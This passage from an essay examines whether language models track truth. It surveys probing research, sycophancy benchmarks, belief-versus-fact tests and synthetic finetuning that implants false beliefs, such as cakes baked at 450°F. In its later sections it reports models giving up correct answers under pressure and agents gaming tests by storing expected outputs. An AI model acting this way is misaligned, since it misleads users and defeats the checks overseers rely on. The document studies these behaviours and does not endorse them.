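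Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use, and a probe might similarly detect information that the model doesn't use. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

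### One direction or two

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get 50%. This happened even when the classifiers had been trained on other negated sentences. The classifiers therefore met the accuracy requirement on the original statements but failed the coherence requirement.

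Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction that separated true from false statements across several topics. They used a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. By altering the activations along this direction while a model judged statements, they could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This was early evidence of use, though only in the task of labelling statements. The evidence on uniformity was weaker because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, plain and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions.

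Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They described two directions, a general one, t_G, that separates true from false in any sentence, and a polarity-dependent one, t_P, that reverses when the sentence contains "not". In a simplified version, let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation, apart from a constant, is then

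h = τ t_G + τ p t_P

A probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum of the two directions, t_G + t_P. The activation for a true negated statement is t_G − t_P, so the probe's score for it is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The score is positive, and the probe is right, if the general direction is stronger. If the polarity-dependent direction is stronger, the score is negative and the probe labels every true negated statement false and every false one true.

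### Backwards in the early layers

Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model. They used four instruction-trained models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate probe at every layer. Some statements needed only recall. These were facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", negated versions of them, and pairs joined by "and". Others needed counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The rest were sums with one, two or three operations, with wrong answers off by at most 10.

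In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on 1,116 plain city statements separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, it reversed true and false on negated statements, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, it classified both plain and negated statements correctly. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

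They say that early probes may capture surface features of the sentence. One such feature could be the association between words. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in text, and they are just as closely associated in the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France". An internal state that measured only this association would separate true from false plain statements perfectly but label negated ones incorrectly. If so, the early layers represent something close to what is usually said, and a better candidate for truth appears only in later layers.

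Probes moved from one task to another with very uneven success. All but the first of these results come from layer 25.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain city facts, layers 4–10 | Negated city facts | about 0 |
| One-operation sums | City facts (plain, negated and joined) | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
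| Two-operation sums | Three-operation sums | below 0.65 |

The second row is the study's best evidence for uniformity, because sums and cities have little in common. The result includes negated statements, which a probe that tracked association would label backwards. The transfer became perfect when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". But the probe was then reading the model just before it would reply, so it might have been detecting that the model was about to agree. Asking the question also changed the truth direction, which for simple city facts was almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question.

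Probes had trouble telling whether statements about counts were true once a list had three cities. With only two, a model can confirm that both are in France without counting. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes' results with the models' own answers, so the probes may have had trouble with longer lists because the models hadn't worked out the counts. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

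Bao and colleagues argue that inconsistency is mostly a weakness of less capable models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only had to beat chance. They also read each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. When the directions are equally strong, the equation predicts a score near zero on negated statements, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

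They also used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. That means it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones, which makes it useful but far from a reliable test of truth.

### Typos, Yoda and French

A person who knows that Paris is in France can still recognize a sentence saying so as true if it contains a typo. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the same holds for ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation to sentences, changed the word order to match the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, because a failure on altered sentences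 might otherwise come from the probe rather than the model.

Perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token, measures how unfamiliar a sentence is to a model. If the average loss rises from 2 to 3 nats, perplexity rises from about 7 to about 20. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened with other models and with three harder sets of questions. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translation lowered the scores more than its small effect on perplexity would predict.

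These results count against coherence, which requires a claim to get the same reading however it is worded. The typo results have a more charitable explanation, since a bad enough typo can remove information needed to judge the claim, such as the name of a city. The translation results are harder to excuse, although a machine did the translating and may have introduced mistakes.

When Haller and colleagues retrained a non-linear probe on negated sentences, negation did not reduce its accuracy. So the model's activations contained information about truth, and the earlier classifiers had failed because they relied on the wrong part of those activations.

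Larger models didn't clearly do better. When measured with the non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust of all the models. When the researchers asked the models directly whether statements were true, the larger Llamas were slightly more robust than the smaller ones.

### Frodo, the jury and the flattering answer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers different kinds of truth. They wrote or adapted thousands of statements that were true by definition, in fact, by logic or within a story, or that were ethically right, along with false or wrong counterparts. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

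This seems like excellent evidence for uniformity, but the direction may be too general. One of the fictional truths, that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, is true only in the sense that Tolkien wrote it. One of the ethical items, a report of having told a jury the correct information, counts as "true" because it is good behaviour. A direction that treats these like the boiling point of water may represent what well-informed people would accept. It could still represent truth, since people also say it is true that Frodo carried the Ring. A better test would use sentences that are true in a story but false in the world, such as "Sherlock Holmes was a real person".

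The same probes did little better than chance on two datasets designed to test for lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 (chance is 0.5). In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then presented true and false statements. The instruction to pretend was therefore enough to stop the probes from sorting the statements by their truth.

The other set tested sycophancy. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered it again after a user who claimed to be an expert gave a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the model may have come to represent the new answer as true, just as a person may sincerely change her mind when a mathematician disagrees with her. In that case, a truth probe that classified the new answer as true would be correct. The probes did better on this set in the base version of the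 same model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), so post-training seems to change how the model represents such answers.

When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that truth directions of different generality coexist, some covering every domain and others only one. This reconciles many earlier results that seemed to conflict. It is less useful in practice, because a researcher needs correct labels from each domain to find the general direction, and a probe based on that direction might still miss a new kind of deception.

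The general direction also did badly on use. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions, pushed a smaller model's activations along various directions, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely. Both effects are tiny. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is only a mixture of the specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

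### Validity and plausibility

If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats. This argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, even though the conclusion is false. A thinker needs to distinguish validity from truth to work out what would follow from a claim she doubts.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 arguments of this type, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. (By "plausible" they mean true in the real world.) They asked models which arguments were valid. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, gave these percentages of correct verdicts when it had to answer at once:

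| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model was 39.1 points more accurate at recognising valid arguments when their conclusions were true, and 30.5 points more accurate at recognising invalid ones when their conclusions were false. The average of these differences, 34.8 points, measures how far content biased its judgements, a kind of bias people also show. When the model worked through the argument in writing first, the bias fell to 9.6 points. In a newer model, Qwen3-14B, the same change reduced it from 21.3 points to 1.4.

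Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the models' activations to compute a validity direction, from "invalid" verdicts to "valid" ones, and a plausibility direction, from "false" verdicts to "true" ones. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. As a check, they compared the validity direction with the directions for two other yes-or-no judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another, and the similarity was never above 0.13. When they pushed activations along the plausibility direction in some late layers, the models changed their verdicts on validity.

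This is better evidence of use than most, because the models acted on the plausibility direction, but they did so when the question was about something else. The finding also fits the suspicion that some truth directions partly represent broad acceptability, which would cover good arguments and good behaviour as well as facts. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, since most valid arguments people write down also have true premises.

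### Boards, streets and dates

Probes for properties other than truth also provide evidence that training on text produces more than word associations. Herrmann and Levinstein mention successful probes for colours, spatial relations and the position on an Othello board. In the Othello case, altering the model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could also recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures and artworks, from Llama-2 models.

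Later work found errors in such internal maps. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always produced valid routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its output included streets that don't exist. The model also performed badly when they forced it to take detours. A model can therefore predict very well from a map that is wrong in many places, as long as the errors rarely affect its predictions.

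Even a perfect map wouldn't show that a model represents truth rather than what is usually said. If every text the model had read put a town on the wrong side of a river, its map would probably do the same. These findings do show that models can combine many separate sentences into one structure, and such a structure could help a model judge claims that no one has made.

### Where truth and common opinion differ

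Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truths. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) more bluntly describes the notion of truth that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". It also reports that, with enough training, models acquire a truth dimension that doesn't depend on vocabulary. So the models aren't only recognising the formal style of an encyclopedia, but they may still be following the majority of their training examples.

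Marks and Tegmark anticipated part of this problem. One of their datasets consists of ordinary text, rather than factual statements, that continues with either a likely or an unlikely token. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trains probes on that dataset, tests them on true and false statements, and treats better transfer as a sign that its way of reading the model is better. For the question of truth, good transfer would be a warning, because a probe that detects only likely text could then score well on a test of truth.

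Popular falsehoods should provide a direct test. Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and their probes separated its true answers from its false ones well above chance. However, they trained and tested the probes on the same collection, so a probe could have learned how the false answers in it tend to be worded. The evidence would be more convincing if a probe trained on uncontroversial facts classified the misconceptions as false. Even then, models are also trained on articles that debunk popular myths, so the probe might be detecting what authoritative sources say.

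Claims that nobody has written down avoid this problem. It is very unlikely that any training text says exactly how many of five randomly chosen cities are in Germany, or gives the answer to a particular sum with three operations. Poulis and colleagues could still tell true five-city claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82. This is some evidence for a truth-tracking state, because it is hard to see how the frequency of those sentences could explain the result. But they needed a probe trained on that task, and the probes did worse on the hardest sums, so the evidence is weakest for the claims that best distinguish truth from repetition.

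None of these studies probed one of the leading models of 2026. The largest models in them have 70 billion parameters, and outside researchers can only probe models whose internals they can access. Qwen3-14B's small bias when it reasons in writing suggests that newer models may do better on hard claims, but also that looking at a single token is the wrong way to study them. If a model works out its answer over several paragraphs, its internal state at the end of the question may not yet contain that answer.

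### A perfect truth direction

Suppose researchers find a direction that separates true claims from false ones, including popular falsehoods, on every subject and in any wording, and that the model relies on this direction when it writes. The model would then have a state that tracks truth, and Shanahan would be wrong that a bare model's mechanisms can't be sensitive to the truth of what it predicts. Herrmann and Levinstein would have good reason to call the state belief-like. Whether the state would be defective when false would still depend on what it is for.

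A grasp of truth would require more than internal states that match the correct labels. In a probing experiment, the researcher, not the model, compares the model's state with the correct label and notices when they disagree. Suppose France moved its capital from Paris to Lyon after a model was trained. The model could still represent Paris as the capital, and despite an excellent record before the move, it might be unable to distinguish between representing a claim as true and the claim being true. Testing this requires telling the model about the move, or letting it look up the capital, and seeing whether it gives up the old claim.

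## Evidence on whether models give the world authority over what they say

A user who tells a model that France has moved its capital to Lyon could be right, mistaken or joking. A model that agrees at once gives authority to the user, while one that insists on Paris regardless of the evidence gives authority to its training text. To give the world authority, the model would have to look for better evidence, such as an official announcement, and change its answer if that evidence confirmed the move.

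Smith uses the word "deference" for giving the world authority over a representation when the two conflict. No single test measures deference in models, but researchers have tested several abilities it requires: distinguishing what someone believes from what is true, revising an answer when evidence contradicts it, keeping an answer when someone merely objects, and admitting ignorance. Some philosophers would expect little from such tests because they think models are indifferent to truth.

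### The charge of indifference

Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. His example of a bullshitter is an orator who gives a pompous Fourth of July speech about his country's founders. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about history.

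In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in this sense. They objected to calling its errors hallucinations, because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, its true and false sentences come from the same process, which is designed only to produce text that looks like human writing. They call speech produced without concern for truth soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead listeners about the speaker's agenda. They were confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

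However, a lack of concern for the truth isn't enough to make something bullshit. A kitchen scale isn't concerned about anything, but its readings aren't bullshit, because its makers calibrated it so that they depend on the weight. The charge must therefore be that nothing in the way a model produces sentences makes them depend on the truth, and post-training could create that dependence.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, is more generous, crediting a system with any belief that helps us predict what it does. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then told him that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. We could predict all these answers if we suppose it believed Balzac married there, though in another trial it said Paris. But beliefs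 don't lead to action without desires, and Frankish thinks a model has only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. Informing or warning people would serve no need of the model's, so Frankish concludes that it never does either and only makes moves in the game.

Frankish takes the rules of this game from the philosopher Paul Grice, including the rule to say what is true or well supported. A model that wanted to play well would have a reason to get things right, just as a chess player who only wants to win still has to see where the bishops are. Frankfurt's orator has no such reason. If Frankish is right, a model isn't quite indifferent to truth, but truth matters to it only as part of the game.

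One could use a test of intention from Ward and colleagues to argue that models want more than this. On their definition, a model intends an outcome if it changes its response when that outcome is going to happen anyway. Suppose a model tells someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance, but recommends aspirin once she says an ambulance is on its way. By this test, it intended her to call one. The largest models in their 2024 study had near-perfect scores for helpful and harmless intentions. But Frankish could reply that repeating useless advice is also a bad move in the chat game, since another of Grice's rules is to be appropriately informative. We may not be able to tell from conversation alone whether a model wants to inform people or just to play the game well.

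### Whether post-training weakens the charge

Frankish treats human feedback as practice that improves a model's play. Practice could make a model more accurate, or it could make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. These are the percentages for the base model and the finished one:

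| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

The finished models gave up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions less often than the base models, but they were much more likely to side with a user on politics or philosophy. The figures for the base models are less reliable because those models often wrote incoherent replies, which the researchers left out. Yang and colleagues found that most of the finished models' sycophancy was already there after instruction tuning, before any training with human preferences, which researchers usually blame for sycophancy.

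OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable results. This kind of training offers the best case for saying that a model's states have the function of being right. Yet during that stage, the rate of giving up correct answers rose by 4.1 points in OLMo 3 and 0.6 points in Tülu 3. This may be because the training rewards a model for reaching the right answer but not for keeping it when someone objects.

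Post-training therefore weakens the charge that models are indifferent to truth on questions with checkable answers, but a model that abandons between 43% and 68% of its correct answers under pressure does not reliably stick to the truth.

### "Do I believe that?"

A person who grasps truth can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested whether language models can do the same. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, even if X is false. Across 15 models, accuracy was 54.4% on tasks about first-person beliefs and 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs.

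Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the published study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. By about the age of four, most children can say where someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it. Models might therefore seem to lack an ability that small children have.

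The result for Mary suggests a different explanation, because a model that couldn't separate belief from fact should have failed there too. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, looked for the cause in ten open models, including several from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, and found that the models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when their reasoning checked the facts and 75.8% of the time when it didn't.

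The models correctly answered 48.3% of questions about false beliefs that used verbs such as "believe" and "think". Instructions to check the facts lowered this to 37.2%, and instructions not to check them raised it to 80.7%.

If a model takes the falsity of a claim as its reason for telling a user she doesn't believe it, it is using facts about the world to answer a question about her mind. Smith's psychologist would make the same mistake if he reported the actual date of the election as the date someone believed it to be. The model is wrong about what its answer should depend on, but this error is nearly the opposite of indifference to truth.

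The models still drew the distinction unreliably. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 points for "I believe" and 50 points for "I vaguely remember". The five largest models were at least 73% accurate on false claims when the user was 80% confident. Their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when she was 100% confident, even though a person's certainty has no bearing on whether she holds the belief she has just stated.

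### Evidence and pressure

Testing whether a model gives way to pressure is harder than it seems. Yang and colleagues took their questions about giving up correct answers from SycEval, a benchmark in which a simulated user objects with increasing force, starting with simple disagreement and ending with a justification and a citation. A model that changes its answer after seeing the citation may be responding to what looks like evidence rather than to pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies the timing of an objection along with its strength, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the answer.

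*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) offers definitions that separate the two influences. Let Q be a question, C a passage of evidence, P some pressure from the user, and π the model's probabilities for its possible answers. A model is independent of pressure if

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

where ∅ means that nobody is applying pressure. It is responsive to evidence if replacing C with a different passage, C′, changes its answers:

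π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q)

Both conditions are needed, since a model that never changed its answer would pass the pressure test. But the evidence condition doesn't require the answer to change in the right direction. A model would satisfy it even if an astronomer's denial that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon made the model more confident that it is visible.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how often models switch from a wrong answer to a right one when given evidence, and from a right answer to a wrong one when told "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. It also presents the same evidence as the user's own claim, because good evidence is still good when a user passes it on.

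Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models sometimes followed the user, but followed apparently credible sources far more often. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers tended to choose the source's.

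Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. This suggests that the models were treating the claim as information and giving it too much weight, more than they were flattering the user.

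Their comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is less encouraging. For half of the questions, the model had first answered correctly, and the prompt then suggested a wrong answer. For the other half, the model had first answered incorrectly, and the prompt suggested the right answer.

| | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

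If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false answers that trustworthy sources gave, and Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Accepting a false answer from a reliable source can be reasonable, since people also have to when they can't check. But Opus 5 barely distinguished between the user and a trustworthy source, so it seems to have resisted pressure largely by rarely changing its answer. Instructions against sycophancy produced the same trade-off within a single model, as did removing a small set of parameters that supported sycophancy in open models. Both made the models less likely to accept good corrections.

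The "evidence" in such experiments is also limited, because the expert, the textbook and their records of accuracy exist only as sentences in the prompt. Models were especially likely to follow an answer that a lookup tool returned, but most were influenced nearly as much when a user only reported that the tool had returned it. A careful person would usually trust an instrument's reading more than someone's report of it. Smith would say that these models respond to a description of evidence, which is hard to rule out with prompts alone.

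Tests with pictures come closer to giving a model something to check a claim against. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that take in both images and text, and found that they adopted a wrong answer 57.9% of the time on average when it was simply stated. An appeal to authority succeeded 45.1% of the time and social pressure 39.8%. If the models had been weighing evidence, the appeal to authority should have had more influence than the bare statement. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a whole group misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time, even though they could see the lines. The comparison is loose because Asch's participants faced a unanimous group, but it shows that people who have a grasp of truth can still give way under pressure.

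### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also train a falsehood into a model and see what would dislodge it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to do this. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They described a world in which this was true, had a language model write documents set in that world, and continued training another model on 40,000 of them mixed with ordinary web pages.

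The trained model also applied the claim in other tasks. It used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and took it into account when it estimated what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on plausible falsehoods of this kind also maintained them through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, and often tried to persuade their opponent. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false made only a small difference. Giving them more time to think didn't help either. One model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

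Slocum and colleagues rightly count this robustness as a sign of deep belief. It is also a weakness in a system that is supposed to defer to the world, because the opponent's arguments were good and the model should have given way. A person brought up on false cookbooks might argue just as stubbornly for 450°F, but she would eventually take a burnt cake out of the oven, whereas the model in these debates had only arguments to go on.

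Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could find the error when the researchers asked it to look for the one in a text that stated the law. Its other knowledge of physics was enough to expose the falsehood, much as the rules of chess expose a bishop on the wrong colour. Haugeland's player would then have to look again or repair something, whereas the model used the law in one setting and rejected it in another.

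False claims in the prompt have a different effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false claim from its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. This is useful because attributing a claim to the prompt leaves open whether the claim is true.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to stop doing this, using documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a statement of its fact in a marked part of the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts as if it had already known them in 86% of its replies to simple questions, compared with 9% before. It sometimes invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. Its new claims were easier to overturn with objections than those produced by Slocum and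 colleagues' method.

People also forget where they heard things and come to treat a rumour as a fact, so losing track of a source doesn't prove that a thinker never had a grasp of truth. But these results show that a model's ability to separate what is in the prompt from what is true can depend on habits that further training can remove. Good performance on a test of deference may reflect a model's recent training more than any lasting commitment.

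### Saying "I don't know"

A model that defers to the world should sometimes decline to answer. Most benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

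p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain. With a target of 0.5, it can expect to gain 0.2 and should answer. Setting t to 0 gives the usual grading, under which any guess is worth making.

To follow this rule, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning it is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% sure. Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a base model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce its log loss, and training would already have done so. The pre-trained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate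 while making its confidence less informative.

However, pre-training calibrates a model to its text. A base model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.7 in the sentence about the Great Wall is perfectly calibrated to what people write but wrong about the wall. Calibration to text and calibration to fact coincide on exam questions because people usually print the right answers.

Abstaining isn't enough to show a grasp of truth either. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, does calculations, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the list gave Paris as the capital of France and France moved its capital, the program would still answer "Paris", because nothing in it represents the possibility that the list is out of date.

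Language models do somewhat better on this point. Slocum and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama model about events after its training had ended, and it declined to answer about half the time because the events were too recent. After training on documents about false versions of those events, it declined only 20% of the time. The original refusals are some evidence that a model can represent a limit on what it knows, although developers may have taught it to refuse in this way.

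Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn to admit ignorance because bluffing has consequences in everyday life, whereas models are mostly tested with exams. These results don't cover how well the leading models of 2026 abstain, so it is unclear whether newer training methods have changed the pattern.

### Agents that check their work

Some errors disappear when a model checks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. An agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools over many steps, can also check by searching for the current capital of France, or by running a program it has written and reading the error message.

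Frankish's argument is weaker against such agents. He thinks we are right to attribute more desires to people than to chatbots because people's talk is connected with everything else they do. An agent's sentences are also connected with its actions and their results. If it concludes that a file is missing, it creates the file, and the program then runs or fails to run.

If an agent's sorting program fails a test, the agent could correct the sorting method or store the expected answer for the tested list. The error message changes the agent's behaviour in both cases, but only correcting the method repairs the program. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses behaviour that satisfies the scorer but not the task.

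An agent that games the tests is highly sensitive to one part of the world, the scorer, like a pupil who works out what the teacher wants to hear. Researchers therefore have to ask both whether an agent revises its work after a check fails and what it treats the check as evidence of. They can investigate the second question by holding back some of the tests.

Tools do not protect a model from pressure either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that placing models in agent software made them more likely to give way. In its experiments, asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false counterclaim changed 15% to 34%. Even OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave up correct judgments in 18% of trials. Earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that the question alone changed 46% of answers across ten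 models, although differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap.

### What could count against Smith

A defender of Smith can accept every positive result here and still deny that any model is committed to the world. The defender can say that a model weighs sources by their record because its developers rewarded it for doing so. Likewise, an agent that corrects its program after reading an error message is in contact with the message, as the computer was with the swapped USB stick, but the standard of correctness belongs to the people who wrote the tests.

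This reply has some force because behaviour is evidence of commitment only if it would be less likely without commitment. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people admitting mistakes, and later training may have rewarded the model for similar words. When it writes "I was wrong about that", imitation and reward are enough to explain the sentence. Sutradhar and Roger face a version of this problem because they rewarded a model for passing one of their tests of belief. They warn that its good scores on that test are now harder to trust.

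The evidence would be much harder to explain away if an agent's program passed every test and the agent still reported that it failed on lists the tests didn't cover. The report would have to lower the agent's score, and nobody could be planning to look at the program again. The agent would also have to make similar reports in medicine and history, without its developers having trained it to, and keep making them when users objected. It would then be treating the task as having authority over the scorer, the user and its own earlier claim of success.

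Smith's defender could reply that even this agent has no stake in being right, but would then need to explain how we know that people have one. We judge that a scientist cares whether her results are true partly from what she does, such as repeating an experiment that came out the way she hoped or withdrawing a paper that nobody else had questioned. We also know that she is a human being like us, with a career and a reputation, which gives us another reason to think she cares. We don't have that reason with a model, so we are justified in asking for more evidence from its behaviour. But if no amount would be enough, the claim that models lack commitment no longer depends on anything they do, and its defenders have to support it with an argument about what models are.
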